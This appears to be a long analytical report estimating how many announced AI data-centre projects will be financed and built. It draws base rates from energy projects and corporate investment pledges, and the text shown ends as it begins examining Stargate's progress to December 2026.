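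In early December it was too soon to know how many of Sightline's 140 sites would open on time. The evidence partly supports both sides. CBRE found 10.9 GW of capacity in the main US markets in the first half of the year, along with record construction and almost no vacant space (Vincent, 2026, *CBRE*). This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that established builders kept delivering. But *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that by September, shortages of workers and equipment were threatening even prominent projects backed by big technology companies. SemiAnalysis had therefore been too quick to treat serious delays as a problem for newcomers.

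Cancellations have become more common since February, when Sightline knew of nine. The spring headlines about cancelled data centres were wrong when they appeared, but they are a little more accurate now. Relae counted 16 cancellations in the third quarter, compared with seven in the same quarter of 2025. Those 16 projects were worth $64 billion, several times the $18 billion that Data Center Watch had recorded as blocked over two years, though the two groups may define a cancellation differently.

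Cancellations at this rate would still leave most of the pipeline intact. Four quarters like the third would stop $256 billion of projects, compared with the $1.4 trillion that GlobalData says developers announced worldwide in 2025. The share for the US alone would be higher, and it could rise further because data centres were a prominent issue in the midterm elections. After the elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk, with the most in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). That is nearly as much as Van Nieuwerburgh's upper figure for everything announced or planned in the US. It is best read as the capacity that hostile politicians could affect, rather than a forecast of how much they will stop.

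### Where money appears in the counts

Most of these trackers don't record whether a project has financing. The counts of opposed projects mainly cover campuses that failed before a construction lender had to decide whether to fund them. Local governments caused 11 of the 16 cancellations Relae counted, through seven formal denials and four zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five projects. A shortage of money or a hostile council could have contributed to some of those withdrawals. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that developers increasingly pull out before a vote they expect to lose and apply somewhere else. A project cancelled in one county may then be announced again in another, in which case the computing capacity is delayed rather than lost.

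Counts based on satellite images are more informative. Construction requires money, so Sightline's 5 GW and SynMax's active sites had at least some funding. But an image can't show whether the sponsor has enough to finish, or whether anyone has paid for the chips. An empty site is even harder to interpret, because the developer may be missing either a loan or a permit. GlobalData's ratings combine all such obstacles in a single judgement.

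Equipment orders come closest to measuring how much money has been committed to a project. SemiAnalysis reports that buyers of on-site power systems now commonly prepay 10–15% to hold a place in the manufacturer's queue. A developer that has paid this deposit stands to lose money if it abandons the project. Without a deposit, a developer may be unable to get the equipment for years. However, a deposit is only a first payment, and the orders are in a database that SemiAnalysis sells.

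Serious funding problems can also stay out of the counts for a long time. In 2026 Anthropic signed a $45 billion contract with Nscale, a British neocloud that planned to supply it from a new data centre in West Virginia. In October, 정 relayed a warning that Anthropic might be able to cancel if Nscale failed to raise the construction money or missed its delivery deadline. Because the project had land and a signed customer, a tracker could reasonably go on listing it as active until Nscale missed a date or withdrew.

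## What share of announced energy projects was financed and built?

Most announced AI data centres aren't due to open yet, so no one can calculate what share of them developers will finish. Energy companies have announced large projects for decades, and researchers have followed several groups of them long enough to see how many opened. The share that opened ranges from about 3% to more than 70%, depending on the group. The shares differ partly because the projects differ, and partly because researchers started counting at different stages and waited for different lengths of time.

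### Power plants in the grid queue

The largest record covers American power plants and grid batteries. A developer that wants to connect one applies to the grid operator, which studies what new equipment the grid would need and who should pay for it. These applications form the interconnection queue. A developer whose project gets through the studies signs an interconnection agreement, which sets the terms and cost of the connection.

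*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), an annual report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tracks 19,510 grid-connection requests that developers made between 2000 and 2019. At the end of 2024, only 13% of the requested capacity was operating. Developers had withdrawn 77% of it, and most of the rest was still waiting. Measured by number of requests, 19% had led to operating projects, so larger projects did worse than smaller ones. Developers had had five years to complete the newest projects and almost 25 to complete the oldest. Even if every remaining project opened, only 23% of the requested capacity would be built.

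The July 2026 edition adds another year and barely changes the result. The American Public Power Association reports that 13% of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2020 was online by the end of 2025. Measured by number of requests, the share was again about 19%, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*.

In Texas, 22% of the capacity opened, compared with 9% in California and 8% in New York. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, connects new plants without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, then cuts their output when the lines are full. Permits and land may also be easier to get in Texas, so the connection rules probably don't explain the whole difference.

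A grid request is weaker evidence of a real plan than most announcements because power plant developers, like data centre developers, could cheaply file several requests for one project. The 13% therefore probably understates the share of seriously planned power plants that opened.

### Carbon capture

Carbon capture equipment separates carbon dioxide from other gases so that a company can store it underground or sell it, mainly to oil producers, who pump it into old fields to push out more oil. *Explaining successful and failed investments in U.S. carbon capture and storage* (Abdulla, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) starts with 149 projects worldwide that planned to store carbon dioxide and open by 2020. Developers had ended more than 100 of them or put them on hold indefinitely, so fewer than a third succeeded.

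The share of projects that went ahead varied widely by type of plant. It was more than 70% at natural gas processing plants, about 60% at other industrial sites and 10% at power stations. Gas companies have separated carbon dioxide commercially since the 1970s because they need to clean the gas anyway.

Kazlou, Cherp and Jewell (2024), in *Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage*, found that 88% of the capacity planned between 1972 and 2017 had failed. This is higher than the failure rate by number of projects, which suggests that the largest projects were the most likely to fail. They estimated that the rate would fall to 76% if each type of project kept its old failure rate but the mix of types matched the plans of 2022, which included fewer power stations. Applying the old average to the new plans would therefore have been too pessimistic, even if developers had not improved.

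Abdulla and colleagues report a failure rate above 80% in their abstract, but the US projects they studied in detail did much better. They found enough documents to score 39 of 51 US projects, and companies had built 20 of those 39, or 51%. Failed projects may leave fewer documents, however, and if all 12 unscored projects failed, the success rate would drop to 39%.

### Green hydrogen

Electrolysers make green hydrogen by using renewable electricity to split water. Odenweller and Ueckerdt's *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* tracked 190 projects due to open in 2023. It compared yearly versions of an International Energy Agency (IEA) database to see whether projects no longer listed for 2023 had moved to a later date or dropped off the list.

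In 2021, developers planned to open 4.3 GW of new electrolysers in 2023. Only 0.3 GW opened in 2023, which gives the study's success rate of 7%. That rate overstates success because the 0.3 GW includes projects added to the database later. Of the capacity listed in 2021, almost none opened on time, 86% was late and 14% had disappeared. Of the 2.6 GW listed in 2022, 3% opened on time, 76% was late and 21% had disappeared.

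These figures measure whether projects opened on time. The share of the 2022 list's capacity that is eventually built could range from 3%, if none of the late projects open, to 79%, if all of them do. Some projects counted as "disappeared" may not have been cancelled, since a project can drop out of a database for other reasons.

The on-time share didn't improve afterwards. *Hydrogen project evaluation*, a page from the Austrian university IT:U, uses newer IEA data and puts it at 4%. Odenweller and Ueckerdt partly blame the pandemic, the European energy crisis and rising interest rates for the earlier results, but that explanation looks less convincing now that the poor record has continued.

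### The reactors of 2007–2009

Between 2007 and 2009, American companies applied for licences to build 28 nuclear reactors. Full construction began on four, two at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. After about 17 years, only the two at Vogtle have opened, or 7% of the 28. Cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand undermined the case for most of the others before anyone spent much on them.

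The V.C. Summer nuclear project failed much later, even though its owners had a way to pay for it. In 2008 two utilities, SCE&G and the state-owned Santee Cooper, hired Westinghouse to build two reactors totaling 2.2 GW for about $9.8 billion, and expected them to open in 2016 and 2019. A new state law let SCE&G charge customers for financing costs during construction.

But no one had yet completed a reactor of this design, and work began before the detailed engineering was ready. As delays and costs mounted, the owners exercised an option in 2016 to fix the price they would pay Westinghouse. The fixed price was meant to protect them from further overruns, as a guaranteed maximum price is meant to protect a data-centre lender, but that protection ended when losses on V.C. Summer and Vogtle pushed Westinghouse into bankruptcy in March 2017.

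Westinghouse's parent, Toshiba, had guaranteed some of Westinghouse's obligations and agreed to pay the owners about $2.2 billion. By then the estimated total cost had risen to around $25 billion. The owners abandoned both reactors on 31 July 2017, after spending about $9 billion, or roughly 90% of the original budget. Toshiba's guarantee reduced their losses but was far too small to pay for completion. A backstop that covers only an AI campus's rent or resale value could also reduce losses without providing enough money to finish construction.

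Vogtle had the same design and bankrupt contractor, but its owners carried on with help from $12 billion of federal loan guarantees and a larger payment from Toshiba. The reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. A forecaster could not have told from the contractor's bankruptcy alone which project would survive, because that depended on whether the owners were willing and able to keep paying.

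The V.C. Summer project may not be over. In October 2025 Santee Cooper chose the investment firm Brookfield, a part-owner of Westinghouse, to negotiate a plan to complete the reactors. If they open, most of the old spending will have been useful, but the reactors will be well over a decade late.

Planned US nuclear projects succeeded more often in the past. Kazlou and colleagues calculate that 45% failed between 1972 and 1982, which implies that a little over half succeeded. Utilities were then part of a much larger building programme, so the 2007–2009 figure reflects the conditions of those years more than nuclear power in general.

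### The rates side by side

The group now called Global Energy Monitor counted about two coal plant projects shelved or cancelled for each one that opened between 2010 and 2014. That implies that about a third of the projects with a known outcome opened, though owners can revive a shelved plant.

| Projects | What counted as announced | Time allowed | Share that opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US power plants and batteries, 2000–2020 | Grid connection request | At least 5 years | 13% of capacity, 19% of requests |
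| Carbon capture worldwide, due by 2020 | Published proposal | Until about 2020 | Under a third of projects |
| Carbon capture worldwide, 1972–2017 | Plan of at least 0.1 million tonnes a year | No fixed deadline | 12% of capacity |
| Green hydrogen worldwide, due in 2023 | Entry in the 2022 database | Until the end of 2023 | 3% of capacity |
| US reactors, 2007–2009 | Licence application | About 17 years | 7% of reactors |
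| US nuclear projects, 1972–1982 | Planned project | No fixed deadline | 55% of projects |
| Coal plants worldwide, 2010–2014 | Proposed plant with a known outcome | No fixed deadline | About a third |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to average. The hydrogen figure would probably rise if the deadline were 2030, while the grid figure would hardly change. The coal figure leaves out projects that were still waiting, so it is higher than it would be if every proposed project were counted.

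### A signed buyer

Abdulla and colleagues studied why some carbon capture projects succeeded. Two people independently scored each of the 39 American projects on 12 attributes, such as its cost and the reliability of its income. The team used two statistical models to look for patterns, then asked 14 specialists which attributes they thought mattered most.

Reliable income was important in both models and in the specialists' answers. Of the 15 industrial projects that succeeded, 11 had arranged to sell their carbon dioxide to oil producers. A contract gives lenders a reason to expect repayment, but buyers choose projects that look likely to succeed, so some of these projects might have succeeded without a contract. With 39 cases and 12 attributes, the models can't separate these explanations well.

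Odenweller and Ueckerdt list the lack of purchase agreements among the main reasons green hydrogen projects fail. In 2025, companies announced agreements for 1.7 million tonnes a year, but the IEA classes only a fifth of the new agreements as firm. A buyer reported as "signed" may therefore have signed only a letter of intent.

Developers of liquefied natural gas terminals usually need binding 15- or 20-year sales contracts before lenders will finance construction. Data centre developers similarly use long leases to get financing. A forecaster can't infer from this requirement what share of proposed terminals will get the contracts.

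A project can fail even when it has a buyer. The owners of V.C. Summer abandoned it although captive customers were already paying for it. A contract fixes income, so it helps most when the developer knows roughly what the project will cost.

### A subsidy that might vanish

The American carbon capture projects that succeeded relied less on government incentives than those that failed. This does not show that subsidies cause failure, because governments tend to support expensive first attempts, which are more likely to fail with or without help. The specialists ranked the credibility of incentives as the most important attribute, and Abdulla and colleagues argue that large projects are vulnerable because politicians can change their minds during the long construction.

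A July 2025 US law moved up the end of tax credits for renewable power. S&P Global (2026) cites this as one reason renewables and batteries have lost ground in the queue, and reports that stand-alone solar fell 22% in the year to June 2026. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* links part of the late-2025 surge in withdrawals to the law.

But solar capacity in the queue fell 12% in 2024, before the law passed, while gas capacity rose 72%. In late 2025, large groups of projects in two regions also reached the point where developers had to commit or leave the queue. The law probably sped up a decline that was already under way, but these figures can't show by how much.

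Hydrogen developers depend more heavily on subsidies. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building all 422 GW of electrolysers announced for 2030 would take $1.3 trillion of subsidies without taxes on carbon emissions. IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026) identifies only $41 billion of announced public funding in its latest year of policy updates. Laws in force back nearly two-thirds of that money, and governments have paid out almost a quarter of it. Forecasts for projects that rely on subsidies should therefore discount both the announced project and the announced funding.

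### Proven technology

Carbon capture provides the best evidence that familiar equipment helps. Projects succeeded far more often in gas processing, where companies knew how to capture carbon, than in power stations, where they mostly didn't. Kazlou and colleagues found similarly high failure rates for other unfamiliar technologies, including 66% for new types of solar power and over 90% for floating offshore wind.

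Larger carbon capture projects have failed more often. All 14 of the most expensive American projects failed in their original form. Developers abandoned 13, and the other, the Kemper plant in Mississippi, dropped carbon capture and became an ordinary gas power station. Most of the 25 cheaper projects succeeded. Wang, Akimoto and Nemet (2021) analysed 263 carbon capture projects and found that each additional million tonnes of annual capacity raised the risk of failure by nearly 50%. If that effect compounds, a project that captures five million tonnes a year is about five times as likely to fail as one that captures one million.

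Yet proven technology doesn't guarantee that a project gets built. Solar panels are among the most reliable and standardised equipment in the energy industry, but only 9% of the solar capacity in the grid queue opened, compared with 17% for gas. A solar developer also needs land, a buyer and an affordable connection, and many developers joined the queue before they had any of these.

### The cost of joining the queue

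Low deposits for joining the queue attract weak projects, which can lower the realisation rate without changing how much developers build. Suppose developers submit requests for 100 GW and finish 13 GW. If a higher deposit deters half of the 87 GW that would have failed, the rate rises from 13% to 23%, but developers still build only 13 GW.

American interconnection queues grew by 20–40% a year from 2019 to 2023, which Interconnection.fyi attributes to low application fees and other low barriers. In 2023, federal regulators adopted rules that raised the deposits developers can lose and required them to control 90% of the land before applying. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the seven main grid operators dropped 460 GW from their queues between 2023 and 2026, and that reforms in California, New York and the mid-Atlantic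 region played a major part.

The projects still in the queue look more serious. The share of queued capacity with a draft or signed interconnection agreement rose from 18% at the end of 2024 to 26% a year later, as the queue shrank and several operators signed record amounts. It is too early to know whether a larger share of these projects will open than in the past. If so, the historical 13% will be too low for the current queue, and a forecaster should expect a similar rise in completion rates wherever grid operators make data-centre developers risk more money.

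Entry cost also helps explain why the reactor figure is so low. A nuclear licence application can cost tens of millions of dollars, which deters casual applicants but is tiny next to a plant costing $10 billion or more. A utility could reasonably pay for a licence just to keep the option of building. The amount a developer risks matters relative to the full cost of the project, and so does whether the developer gains anything by waiting.

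### Starting the count at commitment

Completion rates are higher when the count starts at a later stage, because the weakest projects have already dropped out. Companies started building four of the 28 reactors (14%) and completed two, which is 50% of those started and 7% of the total. Of the 26 that failed, 24 did so before full construction, but the two that failed afterwards wasted far more money.

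Grid data show a similar rise. Of the capacity with interconnection agreements signed between 2000 and 2021, 42% was operating by the end of 2024. Developers had withdrawn 43%, and the rest was still active or suspended. A developer can sign an interconnection agreement without a buyer or a loan, so it is a weaker commitment than a final investment decision. The sample is uneven because many regions don't publish the dates of their agreements, and half the projects come from Texas and a group of central states.

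A final investment decision made little difference to whether green hydrogen projects opened on time. Among projects that had reached a decision or started construction by 2022, only 8% of the capacity due in 2023 opened on time, compared with 3% for all listed projects. Projects without a decision almost never opened on time.

*Clean hydrogen investment reaches $130 billion* (Wright, 2026) reports a far more optimistic figure from the Hydrogen Council, an industry group, which found that 90% of more than 570 committed projects are under construction or operating. This is compatible with the previous result, because a project under construction can still be years late. The Council's figure isn't a completion rate, and it is high almost by definition because companies normally start building soon after they commit. A list of current projects may also leave out those that companies cancelled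 after committing.

Few announced low-emissions hydrogen projects have reached a final investment decision. The IEA expects committed projects to produce 4.3 million tonnes a year by 2030, or 16% of the 27 million tonnes that developers have announced. A year earlier, the share was about 11%. It rose mostly because the announced total fell by 10 million tonnes, while committed production grew by only 3%.

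The IEA also expects commitments to be more reliable for some technologies than others. In an earlier review, it estimated that more than half of planned electrolyser capacity would miss its target date, compared with 20% of planned capacity for hydrogen with carbon capture, a technology that has operated at large scale for longer.

### How many failed for want of money?

None of these studies gives a funding failure rate. Rand and colleagues name project finance as a possible cause of withdrawals, alongside permits, market conditions and a shortage of transmission lines, but they don't divide the withdrawals by cause. Connection costs also make funding problems hard to separate from grid problems. If a grid operator tells a developer to pay $100 million for new lines and the developer withdraws, both the grid and money contributed to the failure.

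More than a third of the 2024 withdrawals with a known stage came late in the process, after developers had received detailed estimates of their connection costs or had signed agreements. This is equally consistent with projects running into costs they couldn't finance and with developers losing a buyer or a permit.

Abdulla and colleagues come closer, because capital cost and reliable income both affect whether a project can borrow. But they measured which attributes were associated with failure and didn't record why each project failed. FutureGen 2.0, a plan to capture carbon dioxide from an Illinois coal plant, also faced new regulations and several lawsuits that contributed to delays. Odenweller and Ueckerdt attribute the hydrogen shortfall to rising costs, a lack of buyers and slow government support, but don't say how much each contributed.

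The V.C. Summer nuclear project shows why it may be impossible to separate financing failures cleanly from engineering failures. Construction stopped because the owners wouldn't pay the remaining cost, which is a funding shortfall in the strict sense. But the cost had more than doubled because of design and construction problems. A forecaster could fairly record the project as either kind of failure, and the choice would change the base rate.

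The energy data therefore can't show what share of data centres will run out of money. They are better evidence for the chance that a project fails for any reason, which is the figure needed to forecast computing capacity.

### Which of these does an AI data centre resemble?

An announced data-centre campus that has requested a grid connection but has no tenant resembles a power plant in the queue to connect. In both cases the developer has spent little and gains from applying early, and the project needs land, permits and grid equipment from the same utilities. If this comparison holds, a completion rate near 13% would be unsurprising for a long list of data-centre grid requests. The rate should be higher for lists of named campuses, which contain fewer duplicates, and analysts' estimates of a third to a half are believable.

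Green hydrogen also resembles the AI boom, because plans grew much faster than companies could build. The capacity announced for 2030 rose from 161 GW to 422 GW in about three years, and 97% of it had no final investment decision. Like hydrogen developers, many AI developers are attempting projects larger than any yet finished. But hydrogen producers struggled to find customers who would pay enough, while nearly every finished data centre in the main American markets has a tenant. Hydrogen's record therefore suggests that AI projects may open late, but it is a poor guide to how many will be cancelled, at least while demand for AI keeps growing.

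For a campus that a hyperscaler has leased, carbon capture at gas processing plants may be a better comparison. In both cases, the builder uses familiar equipment and has a customer before construction starts. More than 70% of those gas processing projects succeeded, but most were far smaller than a gigawatt campus, and the most expensive carbon capture projects have a very poor record.

Reactors are the closest comparison for a huge campus that depends on its own new power plant. Both can require billions of dollars before they produce anything, and one failed contractor can stop the work. Unlike a reactor, though, the campus itself can open in stages. If the $9 billion spent on V.C. Summer had gone into a data centre, the owners might have ended up with several working buildings.

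The stage a project has reached matters more than its industry. Before a campus has a tenant, the grid queue is the best comparison here. Once it has a binding lease, secure power and a construction loan, it is further along than a power plant that has only signed an interconnection agreement, so its chance of eventually opening should be higher than 42%. There should also be less time for something to go wrong, since building a data centre usually takes less time than getting a power plant from grid request to operation. None of the energy studies supports a precise figure for such a campus, and the hydrogen record is a reason to doubt its opening date even after the lenders have signed.

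## What became of large company investment pledges

In many AI announcements, a single company promises the whole sum, often alongside a politician who has an interest in a large figure. Manufacturers and investment firms have made similar promises for years, and some of the best-known are now old enough that we can check whether they were kept.

### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In 2017 the Taiwanese electronics maker Foxconn promised to build a $10 billion LCD screen factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and employ up to 13,000 people. In return it would get $3.8 billion in subsidies, including $3 billion from the state, according to Urban Milwaukee's *WEDC Shifts on Foxconn Contract*. The state's share was mainly tax credits, which Foxconn could earn over 15 years by meeting set targets.

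Foxconn later dropped its original plans, and in 2021 it renegotiated the contract. Its investment commitment fell to $672 million, its jobs target to 1,454 and its maximum tax credits to $80 million, according to Fortune (2022). By the end of 2024 it had invested nearly $717 million and created 1,242 jobs, according to the state's development agency, WEDC (2025). That investment is 7% of what Foxconn pledged in 2017 and 107% of what it pledged in 2021, so a database that replaces old targets with new ones would list the project as a success. The company has since agreed to raise its total investment to $1.2 billion by the end of 2029, which would be 12% of the 2017 pledge.

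Foxconn is the world's largest contract manufacturer of electronics, so a shortage of money probably does not explain the shortfall. Gordon Hintz, a former Democratic state representative, told WPR that a project with 13,000 jobs was never going to happen. The state lost little because it paid only for results. Mount Pleasant risked more because it had borrowed for the project, but village officials later approved Microsoft's purchase of more than 1,000 acres once meant for Foxconn.

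### Intel in Ohio and Magdeburg

In 2022 the chipmaker Intel announced that it would spend $20 billion on two factories in New Albany, Ohio, on a site where it might eventually spend $100 billion. The same year it promised a €17 billion factory in Magdeburg, Germany. Intel described this as the first step in a plan to invest "as much as" €80 billion in the European Union over a decade.

The Ohio site was due to start production in late 2025. Intel now expects the first factory to open around 2031 and the second in 2032. Intel had spent $5 billion by May 2026, including $1.4 billion in 2025, according to Axios' *As stock soars, good vibes are back for Intel in Ohio* (2026). The trade publication Manufacturing Dive puts the project's cost at $28 billion, so Intel had spent about 18% of it by then. At the 2025 pace, the rest would take another 16 years. Spending normally speeds up near the end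 of a project, when chipmakers buy most of their expensive equipment, but Intel would have to spend much faster to meet even the new dates. In August 2026, Intel said the first factory was on track but declined to say how much of the site was complete, according to WYSU's *Slow progress continues at Intel's New Albany semiconductor fab* (2026).

By contrast, Intel postponed construction of the German factory in September 2024 and cancelled it in July 2025, even though Germany had promised to pay €9.9 billion (Fortune, 2024), about a third of the cost, which had risen to €30 billion by June 2023. Intel's new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the company had invested "too much, too soon – without adequate demand" (Brussels Signal, *Intel cancels multi-billion euro chip factory in Germany*, 2025).

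While cutting costs everywhere in 2025, Intel slowed its Ohio project but cancelled its German one. One likely reason for the difference is that it had already spent $3.7 billion in Ohio (WYSU, 2025), whereas the German plans had been on hold for a year. An Intel spokesperson told Axios in 2026 that the company had put billions into the Ohio site. The US government also wanted chip factories at home, which probably mattered.

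### SoftBank's promises to Donald Trump

In December 2016 Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, met president-elect Donald Trump and promised to invest $50 billion in the United States and create 50,000 jobs. SoftBank and the Saudi government had announced the fund behind the promise in October, weeks before the election (CNN, 2016), though Trump said the investment wouldn't have happened if he had lost. Saudi Arabia had committed $45 billion to the $100 billion fund and SoftBank $25 billion, according to Competition Policy International.

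Three weeks later Trump announced 8,000 jobs at the phone company Sprint and the satellite company OneWeb. Both companies then confirmed that these jobs were part of Son's 50,000 (Reuters' *Sprint, OneWeb Say 8,000 jobs Announced By Trump Are Part of SoftBank* (2016)), so adding the two announcements together would count them twice.

Son returned in December 2024 with a promise of $100 billion and 100,000 jobs, a month before SoftBank joined Stargate. Trump said SoftBank would spend the money before the end of his term (Mason and Holland, 2024), so the deadline is January 2029 and it is too early to judge whether SoftBank has kept the pledge. This may be hard to judge even then, because the 2016 money was meant largely for startups, and an investor can buy shares in a startup without anyone building anything. A forecaster therefore can't tell how many factories or data centres SoftBank's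 money will build without knowing what it buys. Some of SoftBank's investments floundered (Fortune, 2024), but they still count as money spent.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, announced a $12 billion factory in Phoenix in 2020. It raised the plan to $65 billion in 2024, $165 billion in March 2025 and $265 billion in July 2026. The first factory has been producing chips since late 2024, and TrendForce reported that the second was about to receive its equipment. The 2020 figure was too low, so discounting it for hype would have made a forecast less accurate.

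TSMC and Intel were building chip factories in the same years, with encouragement from the same governments, but TSMC had customers waiting for its chips and Intel had too few customers. This supports the view that strong demand gets projects built, at least for a company that can pay for most of them itself.

The newest part of TSMC's plan is much less certain than the oldest. In 2026 TSMC's board approved a $20 billion injection into its Arizona subsidiary, according to CommercialSearch's *TSMC Advances $165B Investment Plan With New Capital Injection*. But the company wouldn't say when it would spend the $100 billion it added in July. That pledge followed a trade agreement in which the United States cut tariffs on Taiwanese goods to 15% in return for $250 billion of planned investment. Tom's Hardware observes that a promise dependent on demand satisfies the agreement "without committing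 capital to a schedule". TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

The total is also large even for TSMC. Focus Taiwan reports that the company's worldwide capital budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion, so the Arizona plan equals more than four years of spending at that rate. TSMC's finance chief says a factory costs four to five times as much to build in Arizona as in Taiwan, so the same money builds less there.

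### What happens to pledges in general

People remember these four companies partly because their projects went unusually badly or well, so larger samples give a better idea of what normally happens.

*Words vs. actions* (Hornstein, 2017) compared the investment that foreign companies had contracted to make in China with the money they then used. E&E News' *China isn’t building as many foreign clean tech plants as it promised* describes a similar study by the research firm Rhodium Group of Chinese companies that announced clean-technology factories abroad. For American factories that make products such as batteries and solar panels, the best source is the Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2025 Update*, which tracks spending after each project breaks ground. JLARC, Virginia's legislative auditor, checks whether subsidised companies met their own goals, most recently in *Economic Development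 Incentives 2025* (2025).

| Group | What was measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign companies in China (Hornstein) | Average share of contracted investment made within two years | 59% |
| Chinese clean-tech factories abroad since 2014 (E&E News) | Completed investment, $85 billion of $173 billion | 49% |
| US clean-tech factories, 2018 to September 2025 (Clean Investment Monitor) | Share of announced investment spent so far | About 60% |
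| Subsidised projects in Virginia, 2015–2024 (JLARC) | Share of completed projects that met their investment goal | 63% |
| Subsidised projects in Virginia, 2015–2024 (JLARC) | Share of completed projects that met their jobs goal | 28% |

The results for money are similar, but they don't all measure failure. Much of the unspent money for American and Chinese factories is for projects that companies may still finish. Hornstein's 59% is also based on contracts, which are firmer than press releases, and allows only two years.

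Cancellations make up a small part of the gap. Companies cancelled 52 of 657 American clean-tech factory projects between 2018 and the end of 2025, according to Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor*. The cancelled projects were worth $29 billion, or 10% of the $279 billion announced. Including factories that had closed or never had a site raises the total to 95 projects and $46 billion.

The timing of those cancellations is more worrying for anyone forecasting AI investment, because only $6 billion of the $29 billion came before 2025. At the end of 2024, companies had cancelled a little over 2% of announced investment, and a researcher might have concluded that such pledges were safe. In 2025 they cancelled another $23 billion, nearly all of it in the electric-vehicle supply chain, as tax credits for buyers ended. Cancellations then fell to less than $2 billion a quarter in the first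 half of 2026. Companies in one industry depend on the same customers and policies, so their projects tend to fail together, and a low cancellation rate during a boom is weak evidence about what will happen after it.

The type of technology matters as much for company pledges as it did in the energy record. Companies had spent only $1 of every $10 they announced for American projects to clean up heavy industry, a category that includes hydrogen and carbon capture.

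### Why the jobs figures look so much worse

The Mackinac Center, a libertarian-leaning think tank, found that companies created 10,889 of the 123,060 jobs promised in Michigan subsidy deals between 2000 and 2020, or 9%. Half of the companies created none. The center chose the deals from newspaper headlines, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *State jobs subsidies have a 91% failure rate*, so the sample probably leans towards the most heavily promoted projects. It is therefore a poor guide to ordinary business investment, but perhaps a fairer comparison for AI campuses publicized through press releases.

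In a newer study, Mackinac found that eight large deals since 2019 had created 3% of the promised jobs. The state's development agency called the finding misleading because Ford has until 2028 to create the jobs at one of the sites (Michigan Public's *Michigan's largest corporate subsidies create tiny fraction of promised jobs, report says* (2026)). Bridge Michigan found 22% for a wider set of deals over roughly the same years.

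Jobs are a misleading measure of computing capacity, because a company can build everything it promised and then need fewer workers. For example, JLARC's figures imply that the chipmaker Micron promised Virginia about $3 billion of investment and 1,100 jobs. It delivered $2.1 billion (about 70%) and 415 jobs (about 38%).

Virginia's 63% is probably too high for a huge campus, because most of the projects in that figure were small. Those that received money from one of the state's main funds invested an average of $23 million each. The state also wrote 15 custom deals for large or unusual projects, including Micron's, and has already cancelled five.

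### How pledges get padded

A company can truthfully announce an enormous investment without planning to spend much more than before, most easily by including existing plans. By May 2025, companies and countries had pledged more than $6 trillion of American investment that year, and Goldman Sachs concluded that month that most of the large corporate announcements repackaged earlier plans. Its economists found "near zero correlation" between companies' pledges and analysts' forecasts of their spending, Brown (2025) reports in *A Multitrillion-Dollar Wave of Investment*. CBRE found that about half of large drug companies' pledges related to investments they had already disclosed, and only 10% came with detailed amounts and named locations, according to *US Megaprojects* (Fox, 2026).

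Suppose a company normally invests $15 billion a year in the United States and pledges $100 billion over four years. It would have invested $60 billion anyway, so the pledge adds $40 billion. A forecaster who adds the full $100 billion to a projection based on past spending will overestimate investment by $60 billion, even if the company invests everything it pledged.

Including running costs can also make a pledge larger. In 2022, Intel announced more than €33 billion for research and manufacturing in Europe, about twice the cost of the Magdeburg factory. Research budgets go mostly to salaries, which recur every year and add no factory space.

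Announced totals can also include other companies' spending or hiring. A Michigan deal in 2009 promised 300 jobs at the company itself and 640 "indirect" jobs elsewhere, so more than two-thirds of the total depended on suppliers and local businesses. Governments also count companies' spending in their own pledges. In March 2026 SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, pledged $33 billion for a gas power plant in Ohio, which is also part of the $550 billion that Japan promised in its trade deal with the United States.

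Finally, a sponsor can leave out the deadline or pledge "up to" an amount. Intel's pledge of "as much as" €80 billion set no minimum, so Intel could technically have kept it by spending nothing.

### A test for reading a pledge

To tell a plan from a commitment, it helps to know who is legally bound, for how much, by when, and what it would cost them to withdraw.

Under its 2021 contract, Foxconn had to invest $672 million and create 1,454 jobs by the end of 2025 to earn its full $80 million of credits. If it defaulted, the state could recover all the incentives paid each year, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Gov. Evers Announces Renegotiated Foxconn Contract to Save Taxpayers $2.77 Billion*. Foxconn passed the investment target at least a year early, although it was still 212 jobs short at the end of 2024. The investment target was modest, and the company may already have spent some of the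 money when it signed.

Intel's Magdeburg project does badly on the same questions. Intel made construction conditional on a subsidy that no government had yet approved, so in 2022 neither side owed the other anything. The wider plan covered a decade and set no minimum. Withdrawing was also cheap, because Germany had not paid any of the subsidy (B92) and Intel had nothing to return. A careful reader in 2022 could have seen that Intel could easily leave, but couldn't have known that it would.

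The test isn't foolproof. Foxconn's original deal was also a contract with targets, and the company abandoned it even though that meant giving up most of a $3.8 billion subsidy, evidently because building a factory it no longer wanted would have cost more. A forecaster therefore has to compare the cost of withdrawing with the money the sponsor still has to spend, and that comparison changes as construction proceeds. For TSMC, a forecaster could reasonably count the $20 billion its board has approved and the factories already under construction, but should give the $100 billion added in July much less weight until the company sets dates for it.

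## Stargate: from the $500 billion announcement to December 2026

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX announced Stargate at the White House. They planned to spend $500 billion on American AI infrastructure over four years and to begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". *OpenAI and partners are building a massive AI data center in Texas*, a news report from that summer, gives the target capacity as 10 GW.

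By December 2026, nearly half of the four years had passed. One campus was running, six more were under construction, and OpenAI had leased a much larger one in Ohio where construction had not started. The table sorts the main events by whether each one added a plan, a binding promise, money paid, or working computers.

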